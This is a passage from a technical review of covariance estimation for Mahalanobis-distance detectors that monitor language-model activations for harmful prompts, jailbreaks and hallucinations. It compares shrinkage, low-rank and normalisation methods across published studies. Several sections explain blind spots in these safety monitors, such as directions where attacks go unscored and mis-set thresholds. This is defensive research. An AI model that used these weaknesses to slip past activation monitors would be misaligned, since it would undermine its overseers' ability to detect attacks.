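Ledoit and Wolf acknowledge in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2012) that their linear formula hardly improves on S when the true eigenvalues are widely dispersed or d/n is small. They therefore correct each eigenvalue separately. The ideal replacement for the eigenvalue of a sample eigenvector u is uᵀΣu, the variance of new data along u. They estimate it from the sample eigenvalues using the Marchenko–Pastur equation. For the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100,000, an ideal correction would return the other 4,095 eigenvalues to about 1 and leave the large one nearly unchanged. The 2012 method requires d < n, but later versions also cover d > n and can handle 10,000 dimensions.

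Ledoit and Wolf warn that inverting the best estimate of a covariance matrix does not give the best estimate of its inverse. When estimating the inverse, the ideal weight along a unit vector u is uᵀΣ⁻¹u, where Σ is the true covariance. Suppose u lies halfway between two eigenvectors of Σ, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01. New data have a variance of 0.505 along u, and inverting that gives a weight of 1.98, but uᵀΣ⁻¹u is 50.5, about 25 times as much.

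It isn't obvious whether a detector should weight each direction u by 1/(uᵀΣu) or by uᵀΣ⁻¹u. With the first weight, every direction adds exactly 1 on average to a harmless input's score, so the average score is d. This matches the mean of the chi-squared distribution, but not its spread. With the second weight, the direction in the example would add 25.5 on average. The second weight gives a closer entry-by-entry approximation to Σ⁻¹, which is a different goal from keeping the average score correct.

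### Estimators designed for detection

Two groups derived shrinkage rules for the Mahalanobis distance itself. In *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019) assume the data consist of a signal in a few directions plus noise of variance 1 in every direction. They estimate the distance of the signal alone by minimising the largest possible error in D² for a displacement of length 1.

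A signal direction with variance ℓ above √γ produces a sample eigenvalue of about 1 + ℓ + γ + γ/ℓ. The optimal rule solves this formula for ℓ and uses 1/ℓ as the weight. At γ = 0.5, a signal with ℓ = 2 produces a sample eigenvalue of 3.75. The optimal rule gives the correct weight, 0.5, while subtracting the noise variance and taking the reciprocal would give 0.36. However, the worst-case error falls only from 0.31 to 0.27, because the sample eigenvector is still misaligned with the signal. If ℓ is at or below √γ, here 0.71, the sample eigenvalue cannot be distinguished from those of the noise. Gavish and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can recover such a signal.

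The rule gives zero weight to everything outside the detected signal directions. That makes sense if the rest is measurement noise, but in a safety detector it creates the same blind spot as the pseudo-inverse.

Robinson and Latimer instead maximise the power to detect a shift in the mean, measured as the average amount by which an attack raises the score, divided by the standard deviation of harmless scores. This requires assuming a covariance matrix Ω for the random shift that an attack causes. If Σ were known, the best matrix for scoring weak shifts would be proportional to Σ⁻¹ΩΣ⁻¹. If Ω is proportional to Σ, meaning that shifts tend to be larger in directions where harmless activations vary more, this matrix is proportional to Σ⁻¹ and gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If shifts are equally likely in every direction, it is proportional to Σ⁻², which weights each direction by one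 over the square of its variance. So even when Σ is known exactly, the Mahalanobis distance is the best quadratic score for weak shifts only if Ω is proportional to Σ.

Since Σ is unknown, Robinson and Latimer keep the eigenvectors of S and derive the eigenvalue correction that maximises the criterion for a given Ω. They report up to 50% more power than leading alternatives at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Their correction had a clear advantage in simulations with 200 dimensions, but it roughly tied with a nonlinear Ledoit–Wolf estimator in a real-data test that used 182 signal-strength readings from radio sensors to detect people in a laboratory. With 300 reference examples, the curve for the uncorrected S overlapped with the Ledoit–Wolf curve. Robinson and Latimer suspect that the readings were not independent, and it would be reasonable to suspect the same of prompts.

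### Few-shot intent detection

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested shrinkage on language-model activations with very little data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa (d = 768) to recognise user intents from five examples per intent, then used the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any intent's mean to detect requests that matched none of them.

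The first experiment varied only the covariance. On the ROSTD dataset, with the same fine-tuning regime, AUROC was 85% using a pseudo-inverse of S from 60 examples and 99% using a covariance from about 30,000. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, when S was still singular, so invertibility can't be the main requirement. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to sample size. If the 60 examples were the ones used for fine-tuning, their activations were probably less spread out than those of new requests.

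The 30,000 examples would not exist in practice, so Talur and colleagues next compared estimators that use only the few-shot examples. These are the AUROCs in percent with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 draws:

| Dataset | Examples | γ | Pseudo-inverse of S | Diagonal | Shrinkage, ρ = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf | Best method without a covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 51 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
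| SNIPS | 25 | 31 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 12.8 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 1.02 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

Every correction produced a large gain on the first three datasets, and even the diagonal covariance stayed within half a point of the others. With 15 examples, S can contain very little information about correlations among 768 coordinates, so the benefit presumably came from giving some weight to the hundreds of directions that have zero weight in the pseudo-inverse.

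The CLINC150 result is harder to explain. At 750 examples γ is almost exactly 1, where theory predicts that the pseudo-inverse is at its worst, yet it scored within half a point of shrinkage. One likely reason is that 750 examples span up to 749 of the 768 dimensions, leaving few directions in which an unfamiliar request could differ without being detected, whereas 15 examples span at most 14. AUROC also ignores any inflation that affects familiar and unfamiliar requests alike, and much of the damage at γ ≈ 1 takes that form. A third possibility is that the software's pseudo-inverse treated the smallest eigenvalues as zeros, removing the most unstable directions. The published results don't separate these explanations or show whether a threshold would have held.

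With ten examples per intent, CLINC150 provides 1,500 examples. At that size, keeping the correlations in S helped slightly: the pseudo-inverse and shrinkage both reached about 96.1%, compared with 95.7% for the diagonal covariance.

### The HERALD detector

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses shrinkage in one step of HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts. HERALD fits LDA separately at every layer to the last-token activations of harmful and safe prompts, using a Ledoit–Wolf covariance, and keeps only the resulting direction. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine between the activation and that direction at each layer. Seven features summarise the sequence of cosines, including its final value, its average, how steadily it rises and the layer where it first exceeds a threshold. A neural network with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt from these features.

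Mohammad and Bayazıt compared four ways of inverting the covariance. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Method | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | With 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal covariance | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

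The raw inverse is unusable. On Llama-8B it does worse than replacing every LDA direction with a random one, which gives 77.2. The choice among the other methods matters much less. Ledoit–Wolf leads the ridge by only 0.3 or 0.4 points in the three model columns, less than the half-point difference that Mohammad and Bayazıt treat as significant. At 100 examples the fixed ridge is ahead in their table, 81.7 to 79.6, although they write that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage there. The Ledoit–Wolf formula may shrink too little on a steep spectrum, which would explain the ridge's lead, but a single comparison can't establish that.

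The covariance adds little in this system. The difference between the class means, which requires no covariance, reaches 85.8 on Llama-8B, half a point below LDA. The gain was much larger in the hallucination study described earlier, where LDA with shrinkage had an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.834 for the mean difference.

A shortage of examples may not fully explain why the raw inverse failed. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the failure to having far more dimensions than training examples, but they also report results for 10,000 examples and for a larger full training set, and 10,000 exceeds d = 4,096. Unless the comparison used a smaller sample, S should have been invertible in principle. Near-duplicate prompts could still make it almost singular. In early layers, S could also be almost singular if every prompt ends with the same formatting token, because that token's activation would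 contain little information about the rest of the prompt.

### Shrinkage LDA on frozen embeddings

The benefit of shrinking the covariance also depends on the model that produces the activations. Qu compared shrinkage LDA with a tuned logistic-regression probe and a nearest-centroid classifier, which uses Euclidean distance to each class mean. The comparison covered four text datasets, three embedding models, and two, three, five or ten examples per class. Qu applied the Ledoit–Wolf formula to the pooled deviations from the class means. Some software instead shrinks each class's covariance separately, which fails with only two examples per class.

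On E5-Mistral, a decoder-based model with d = 4,096, shrinkage LDA beat the probe in all 16 settings, by 3.1 percentage points on average, and nearest centroid in all 16, by 7.1 points. On BGE-large, a bidirectional encoder with d = 1,024, it fell below nearest centroid in all 16. The accuracies for 77 kinds of banking query, with five examples of each, show the reversal:

| Classifier | BGE-large | E5-Mistral | E5-Mistral reduced to 1,024 dimensions |
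|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 84.6% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Tuned linear probe | 85.4% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 82.1% | 76.0% | 75.4% |

The last column shows that LDA keeps its advantage after the reduction to 1,024 dimensions, so the number of dimensions isn't the main cause. Qu suggests that distances in E5-Mistral's raw embedding space reflect meaning poorly and that dividing by the within-class covariance corrects much of this. On BGE-large the raw distances already work well, so the estimated covariance adds more noise than information. Qu didn't measure the geometry directly, and E5-Mistral was the only decoder-based model in the study. The result is encouraging for shrinkage in safety detectors because the language models they monitor are also decoders, but E5-Mistral had extra training to produce embeddings.

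Qu also measured the numerical instability of the pseudo-inverse methods mentioned earlier. Running the same computation with 16, 8 or 1 processor threads changed accuracy by up to 7 percentage points for one method and 12 for another. For the method whose matrix should have been exactly zero, the change reached 57 points. The number of threads affects the order in which a computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. These errors are normally harmless, but when many eigenvalues are exactly equal, they determine which eigenvectors the software returns. The versions with a ridge chosen by cross-validation gave identical accuracies with all three thread counts.

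### Unmeasured directions and theoretical thresholds

Shrinkage makes a distance computable in directions where the sample had no variance, but the variance it assigns to them is a guess. At d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, an identity target gives all 3,097 unmeasured directions the same weight, so the detector uses ordinary Euclidean distance within that subspace. Unlike the pseudo-inverse, it will respond to an attack there, but it can't distinguish a displacement that is common among harmless prompts from one of equal length that never occurs. Nonlinear shrinkage has the same limit because it keeps the sample eigenvectors and has no basis for treating the zero eigenvalues differently from one another. A diagonal target varies the weights using the variances of single coordinates, but the sample still contains no information about how those coordinates vary together in the unmeasured directions.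 Only more examples or a justified assumption about the structure of Σ can supply that information.

Shrinking the covariance also doesn't make the chi-squared threshold valid. With the power-law spectrum, 1,000 Gaussian examples and the Ledoit–Wolf weight, training examples score about 985 on average, while new harmless inputs score roughly 31,000. The chi-squared cutoff of 4,309 would flag nearly all of these new inputs, as would a cutoff set at any percentile of the training scores. On the two-level spectrum, the chi-squared cutoff would flag almost nothing, as with the earlier ridge. The F law doesn't apply on either spectrum.

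The leave-one-out formula for shrinkage predicts the jump from 985 to about 31,000, if ρ and the target stay fixed when an example is removed. But its denominator is about 0.03 here, so an error of 0.01 in it would change the predicted score by 25% or more. Scores from harmless prompts not used in the fit avoid this sensitivity.

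## Low-rank models and projection to fewer dimensions

With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a developer has to assume something about Σ in the directions that the sample doesn't cover. A common assumption is that harmless activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, k. Developers use this idea in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- Truncation keeps the top k principal components, which are the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues, and discards the rest. The score is the sum of aⱼ²/lⱼ over those k directions only.
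- A low-rank-plus-noise model keeps the same k components and treats everything else as noise with one variance, σ². Its score has an extra term, the squared length of the displacement outside the k directions divided by σ².
- A supervised projection uses labelled harmful examples to choose the directions. LDA is the version with a single direction.

Suppose harmless activations have a variance of 10 along one direction and 1 along all the others. A new input lies four units from the mean along one of the low-variance directions. Truncating to one component gives this input a score of 0, while the low-rank-plus-noise model gives it 16. A supervised projection picks up the shift only if the labelled attacks moved activations in a similar direction.

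At d = 4,096 and k = 64, a low-rank-plus-noise covariance has about 260,000 free parameters, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance. Whether a few hundred or a few thousand examples are enough to estimate them depends on how far the variance along the k directions exceeds the noise variance.

### The spiked covariance model

The standard model for this question is the spiked covariance model. Every direction has noise of variance 1, except for a few "spikes" with a larger variance ℓ. (Here ℓ includes the noise. The rule of Gavish and colleagues described earlier used the signal variance alone, which is ℓ − 1.) As d and n grow together, a spike separates from the noise eigenvalues of S only if

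ℓ > 1 + √γ.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the largest eigenvalue as "popping out" of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution at this point, which statisticians call the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Above it, the sample eigenvalue approaches

ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)),

and the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction approaches

c² = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

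*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* gives these limits for any positive γ, so they also cover samples with fewer examples than dimensions. At or below the transition, the largest sample eigenvalue is what pure noise would produce. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that the corresponding eigenvector then becomes orthogonal to the true direction.

Take γ = 4, which is 1,024 examples at d = 4,096. The transition is at ℓ = 3, and pure noise produces sample eigenvalues up to 9. A single spike then gives these values:

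| True variance ℓ | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine | Variance of new data along the estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 0.66 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 0.92 | 46.2 |

A direction with ten times the noise variance is therefore easy to detect, but its estimate is off by about 36 degrees, which is a squared cosine of 0.66 with the true direction. Raising that to 0.95 would take about 9,700 examples. A direction with twice the noise variance has no visible effect on the eigenvalues.

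### Correcting the eigenvalue

The error in the eigenvalue is systematic, so a developer can undo it. Solving the first formula for ℓ gives

ℓ = ½ [ (l + 1 − γ) + √((l + 1 − γ)² − 4l) ],

where l is the sample eigenvalue. With l = 14.4 and γ = 4, this returns 10.

No such formula exists for the direction. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the estimated eigenvector is equally likely to lean towards any of the 4,095 directions perpendicular to the true one, and the developer can't tell which from S. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* restates the classical result that the leading eigenvector converges to the true one only if d/n goes to zero. Otherwise the developer needs more examples or outside knowledge, such as sparse PCA's assumption that the direction involves only a few coordinates.

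Restoring the true eigenvalue isn't always best, because the estimated direction is still wrong. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) derives the best replacement under 26 measures of error. The paper assumes γ ≤ 1, but its formulas use only ℓ and the cosine, so they can be applied to the example. To minimise the largest error along any direction, the sample eigenvalue of 14.4 should become 10, the true value. To minimise the squared error summed over the covariance entries, it should become 6.9, the variance of new data along the estimated direction. To minimise the squared error in the inverse, it should become 2.5. The values 6.9 and 2.5 correspond to the two weights in the earlier discussion of nonlinear shrinkage, and 6.9 keeps the average harmless score correct.

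Under all 26 measures, every eigenvalue inside the noise range should be set to 1, the noise variance. The resulting low-rank-plus-noise model gives the corresponding directions a weight of 1, whereas truncation gives them a weight of 0.

Truncation is the right choice when the part it discards is measurement error. Gavish and colleagues simulated points on a curved surface in 100 dimensions, added noise, and measured how accurately each method recovered the distance within the surface. With 100 examples and the lowest noise level, the error of their truncation rule was about a ninth that of the classical pseudo-inverse. But the target distance in that simulation excluded the noise by definition, and a language model's activations have no measurement error in this sense.

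### Signals in low-variance directions

The main objection to truncation is that harmful inputs may differ from harmless ones in the directions it deletes. Under the power-law spectrum with exponent 1.2, the top 64 components account for about 74% of the variance but only 1.6% of the average harmless D².

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a clear case of this in image classifiers. They were puzzled that the detector of Lee and colleagues worked so well, because a classifier's features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class, which conflicts with a shared covariance. Using the same pair of datasets as Lee and colleagues (CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers) and a network with 512 features, they computed the distance from subsets of the principal components:

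| Components in the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% |
| 1 to 9, about 70% of the variance | 88.1% |
| 10 to 512 | 94.1% |
| No covariance (Euclidean distance) | 89.3% |

Removing the nine largest components did not lower the AUROC, while keeping only those nine lowered it by almost six points. By contrast, in a similar split for classification, a logistic regression reached 94.1% accuracy on the first nine components, the same as on all 512, but only 20.5% on the other 503. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the distance detects outliers through information that the classifier barely uses. A distance from a single overall mean, which ignores the classes, also had an AUROC of 93.9%.

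The result is strong evidence that high variance is a poor guide to which directions matter for detection. But γ was only about 0.01, so the small eigenvalues were estimated accurately, and the experiment doesn't show that a developer with 1,000 examples could use the same signal. Keeping only nine components is also a severe cut, and Kamoi and Kobayashi chose that number arbitrarily.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports a broader test on recent vision models, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The test recomputed each detector's error rate using only the first K directions, then only the last K, for increasing K. Some models nearly reached their best result with a few leading directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. One vision transformer, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best using mainly the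 low-variance directions.

They also measured how much more each direction adds, on average, to the scores of outliers than to those of familiar images. One model had larger differences than another in many directions but detected outliers no better. A difference in averages helps only if it is large compared with the spread of the scores, and dividing by a small eigenvalue increases both the difference and the spread.

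How much truncation hurts detection therefore depends on the model and the outliers. In Ren and colleagues' image experiments, for instance, the useful directions were the ones with the largest variance. A safety team can't determine this from the spectrum alone, because the spectrum describes harmless inputs, not attacks.

### Keeping the residual

A residual term partly answers the objection. With 1,000 examples, a developer can't estimate thousands of small variances individually, but can estimate their average well because it pools all of them. The low-rank-plus-noise model uses that average, so an attack that moves activations far outside the k components still raises the score.

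The comparison by Janiak and colleagues includes ViM, a detector of this type that combines the length of the residual with the classifier's outputs. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, ViM let through 38.2% of outliers, averaged over 12 models and five outlier datasets, compared with 37.2% for the full Mahalanobis distance. On one vision transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet, ViM let through 53.0% and the Mahalanobis distance 45.7%. The residual seems to preserve much of the signal, although an unknown part of ViM's performance comes from the classifier outputs.

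The model's weakness is that it assumes equal variances in all the discarded directions. Under the same power-law spectrum with k = 64, the 65th direction gets 22 times the weight its variance justifies, and the last direction gets only 15% of the weight it should. The residual therefore mostly measures displacement in the discarded directions with higher variance, and the detector can still miss a subtle attack in those with the lowest.

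Adding the two terms together can also hide a clear shift within the 64 kept directions, because the residual sums the noise of the other 4,032. Even with a known covariance, a detector that uses the total needs the shift of about 14.5 calculated earlier to catch half of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. If each term has its own threshold, set to a 0.5% false alarm rate, a shift of about 5.8 within the kept directions is enough, while a shift in the residual has to be about 15.3, slightly more than with the total.

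### TrajGuard, PALE and WAQS

Three recent methods for language models use a low rank, each in a different way:

| Method | Rank | Source of the directions | Examples | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajGuard | 64 in each of eight layers | Principal components | 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions | Average attack success falls from 52–75% to 2–10% on four models |
| PALE | 5 per class | Principal components of each class | Generated answers to about 610 to 7,470 questions, depending on the dataset | AUROC of 58% to 85% on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model |
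| WAQS | 1 to 16 | Learned from labels | 256 in a timing test | Accuracy of 94.7% at rank 4, against 92.9% for a linear probe |

TrajGuard monitors a response while the model writes it. At each step, it averages the activations of the last three tokens, projects the average onto 64 components, and subtracts the distance to the malicious mean from the distance to the benign mean. It smooths this score over time and averages it over the eight layers. If the score exceeds a threshold for three consecutive steps, the language model itself judges whether the response is unsafe. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on a benign validation set, aiming for at most 0.5% false alarms.

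Without the judge, the detector added 18.4 percentage points to the false alarm rate on a benign test set, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. Estimation error in the covariance is an unlikely cause of these false alarms, since γ is below 0.01 after the projection. Many of the test prompts were harmless questions on sensitive topics, which may resemble malicious prompts more than the validation prompts did. The score also has many chances to cross the threshold in a response of up to 128 tokens. Liu and colleagues varied the smoothing window and the number of consecutive steps but not the rank, so their results don't show how projecting to 64 dimensions affects the detector's performance.

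To detect hallucinations, PALE has a language model generate both truthful and hallucinated answers, averages each answer's token activations, and fits a Gaussian with five principal components to each class. The score is the difference between a new answer's distances to the two classes. Li and colleagues centre each class on its own mean before they extract the components. If the difference between the two means is orthogonal to both sets of five directions, it has no effect on the score. Extracting components from both classes together would reduce this risk, because a gap of length δ between the means of two equally large classes adds δ²/4 to the variance along that direction.

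The results are also weaker than the paper's text suggests. Li and colleagues write that PALE beats HaloScope, an earlier method, by 6.5% on TruthfulQA with LLaMA, but their table shows 73.2% for PALE and 70.2% for HaloScope, a difference of three points. In the same table, asking the model to evaluate its own answer reaches 81.8%. On the conversational dataset CoQA, PALE has an AUROC of 57.9%, while perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the text is under the model, reaches 69.8%. PALE did beat a direct classifier on all four datasets, but the whole method differs between the two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rank.

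WAQS is a supervised projection. Its score is a linear probe plus a quadratic term,

f(x) = (Uᵀx)ᵀ(Vᵀx) + wᵀx + b,

where U and V are matrices with R columns each. Training on labelled examples chooses U, V and w directly, so the method doesn't estimate a covariance and can use a low-variance direction if the labels support it. At d = 4,096, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, a rank-1 quadratic probe has 12,289 and a rank-16 probe has 135,169. With the 256 examples of the timing test, even rank 1 means 48 parameters per example.

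The quadratic term adds little to detection. Zhu and Khalili report an AUROC of 0.997 for the linear probe and 0.992, 0.980 and 0.996 for ranks 1, 2 and 4. Since the linear probe orders the prompts at least as well, the gain in accuracy at rank 4 may come from a better-placed cutoff. WAQS is mainly for steering, which means changing the model's activations to change its behaviour. The quadratic term did help with steering, but results did not steadily improve with rank. In one jailbreak test on Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 4%, 5%, 1%, 4% and 4% at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

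### Choosing k and the threshold

Many developers choose k so that the components account for a fixed share of the variance, often 90%. This rule doesn't separate signal from noise. On pure noise with γ = 4 and 1,024 examples, it would keep nearly 800 components. The broken-stick rule compares the eigenvalues with the pieces of a randomly broken stick. In a review printed with *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data*, John Spouge objects that this rule ignores the amount of data, even though more data makes weaker components detectable.

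Under the spiked model, developers can keep the eigenvalues above σ²(1 + √γ)², the upper edge of the noise. This threshold accounts for sample size, but it requires a good estimate of σ² and noise of equal variance in all directions. A power-law spectrum has no clear edge. According to Gavish and colleagues, it is often unrealistic to assume that the true rank is known, and estimating it is very hard. Developers can also compare several values of k by how well they detect known attacks, but this requires labelled examples and may favour a k that misses new kinds of attack.

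Whichever rule is used, scores from the examples used to choose the components are a poor basis for the threshold. Suppose harmless activations have 64 spikes of variance 10, with γ = 4 and d = 4,096. The estimated components fit noise in the training examples as well as signal, so they capture more of a training example's displacement than of a new example's. The residual averages about 3,750 for training examples and 4,230 for new harmless inputs, with a standard deviation of around 100. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training residuals would therefore flag nearly every new harmless input.

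The truncated score has the opposite error. Each component adds 1 on average to a training score but only 6.9/14.4, or 0.48, to a new one, so training examples average 64 and new harmless inputs about 31. A cutoff of 93 would give a false alarm rate of a few percent if the 64 directions had been fixed in advance. Here it produces almost no false alarms, but an attack must score about three times the harmless average to trigger an alarm, so the detector misses attacks that a correct threshold would catch.

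Trying several values of k and keeping the best one adds a selection effect, which makes the chosen detector look better than it is. Suppose 20 detectors all have a true false alarm rate of 1%, and the developer tests each on 500 harmless prompts. Each would flag five on average, but if their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically flag only one, for an apparent rate of 0.2%. Detectors that differ only in k make many of the same errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

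Supervised projections can fail even more severely. With 1,000 prompts in general position in 4,096 dimensions, there is always a direction along which all the harmless prompts have one value and all the harmful prompts have another, even if the labels are random. The harmless training scores then have zero variance, and any threshold between the two values gives no training errors. Penalties on large weights prevent this exact outcome, but the training scores still understate how much scores vary on new inputs. To set a valid threshold, the developer needs harmless prompts that were not used to choose the directions or the rank, or to estimate the covariance.

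## Activations that are not Gaussian or not independent

The formulas for false alarm rates and detection power assume that the examples are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. Activations violate both assumptions, but this affects some of the earlier results much less than others.

The zero eigenvalues of S when n is below d, the fixed sum of the training scores and the leave-one-out identity follow from algebra alone, so they hold for any data. The Marchenko–Pastur law requires only that the coordinates, after rescaling by Σ, are independent and do not have extremely heavy tails. Under the same conditions, the spread of D² changes only moderately. If every rescaled coordinate followed a Laplace distribution, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, the standard deviation of D² at d = 4,096 would rise from 90.5 to 143.

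### Variation in vector length

Vectors with thousands of independent coordinates have almost constant length, so this condition rules out activations whose overall length varies between inputs. Elliptical distributions allow this variation by multiplying all coordinates of an example by one random factor R. According to *Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue of high-dimensional covariance matrices* (2019), most random matrix work on covariance assumes independent coordinates, which excludes almost all elliptical distributions. *High-dimensional covariance matrices in elliptical distributions with application to spherical test* (2018) gives the multivariate t distribution as an example where the sample eigenvalues do not follow the general Marchenko–Pastur law.

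A modest variation in length hardly affects the eigenvalues but greatly affects the distance. Suppose R varies by 10% between harmless inputs. D² is proportional to R², so it varies by about 20%, which is 819 at d = 4,096. Adding the ordinary Gaussian variation of 90.5 gives a standard deviation of 824. The first four rows below assume that the developer knows Σ exactly:

| | Constant R | R varies by 10% |
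|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of D² | 90.5 | 824 |
| Harmless inputs above the chi-squared cutoff of 4,309 | 1% | 38% |
| Correct cutoff for 1% false alarms | 4,309 | about 6,200 |
| Shift Δ that the detector catches half the time at that rate | 14.5 | about 46 |
| Mean squared eigenvalue error of S when Σ = I | γ | 1.04γ |

More data can't reduce these losses. They are also much larger than the loss from estimating Σ from two examples per dimension, which raised the required shift only from 14.5 to 17.3.

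The 10% is only an illustration, and the true figure depends on the model, layer and token. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that activation lengths at the first token of a prompt have their own distribution in Llama and Qwen models, and that lengths in Gemma models vary more across many layers. A developer should therefore measure the variation on the activations the detector will use.

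### Mahalanobis++

In the most thorough study of this problem, *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others of similar accuracy. They sampled features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of real ImageNet features. In SwinV2-B, where the distance performs poorly, the real lengths varied far more than the sampled ones, both within and between classes.

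As a result, the score depended heavily on the length of the feature vector, and images with short vectors got low distances whether or not they were familiar. When Müller and Hein doubled the length of every outlier's features, the detector caught all the outliers, and when they halved it, the detector missed them all. It also accepted the zero vector as familiar.

Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and do the same to each new input. They tested it on 44 networks and five outlier datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The average share of outliers missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and normalising helped on 41 of the networks. On one network the share fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, and without that network the average gain would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6. With the relative distance of Ren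 and colleagues, the average share missed fell less, from 41.8% to 38.9%.

Müller and Hein also measured how far each class's variance differs from the pooled variance. They took the relative difference along a random direction, squared it, and averaged over directions and classes. A value of 0.26 means a class's variance typically differs from the pooled variance by about half.

| Network | Variance deviation, before and after | Outliers missed, before and after |
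|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26, 0.12 | 41.6%, 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24, 0.15 | 39.8%, 32.5% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21, 0.14 | 25.5%, 21.0% |
| ViT-B (augreg training) | 0.05, 0.05 | 25.7%, 28.3% |

Sampling noise can't explain these deviations. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances, the expected deviation is 2 divided by the number of images per class, which is under 0.002 for ImageNet. The deviation alone doesn't predict how well outliers are detected. EVA02-B violated the assumption four times as strongly as the augreg network but missed about as few outliers before normalisation. The augreg network's lengths already varied little, so normalising had no violation to correct, and detection got slightly worse.

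Full normalisation is not always best. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, an earlier version of their study of image detectors, introduced an adjustable exponent β, where 0 leaves vector lengths unchanged and 1 makes them all equal. They predicted a suitable β for each network using only the geometry of familiar data, and this generally worked better than setting β to 0 or 1.

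Normalising works best if the mean and the spread grow together, so that a longer activation is a scaled-up copy of a shorter one. It helps little if the mean stays fixed and only the deviation from it grows. Suppose the squared length of the mean is ten times the average squared deviation. An input with a 10% larger deviation is then only about 1% longer overall, so its deviation is still about 9% too large after normalising.

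Scaling activations to a common length is still worth trying on language models. In Llama-type models, each attention or feed-forward block already rescales its input to a standard length, so it responds only to the activation's direction. *LatentBiopsy*, the detector of harmful prompts in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), goes further by scoring only the angle between a prompt's activation and the leading principal component of safe activations. This avoids inverting a covariance matrix but reduces thousands of dimensions to one number. The gains from scaling on image networks may not carry over in full, because they came partly from aligning a thousand classes with different typical lengths, and a safety detector may have only one or two classes.

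### Massive activations

Many language models have massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B they last from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32, so they can appear in the inputs to a detector at almost any middle layer.

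Their size varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Where the values were large, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta et al., 2026) found a milder concentration in eight models, with 9% of the variance in the largest coordinate on average and 19% in the top five. But in the middle layers of all eight, nearly all the variance lay in a single direction, so the lower figures presumably come from other layers.

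Studies also differ on which tokens have massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3.2-1B five random tokens and still found values of about 400 at the first token, with ordinary values at the other four. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in every token's representation in Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia models. A detector that reads only the last token avoids massive activations in the first case but not in the second.

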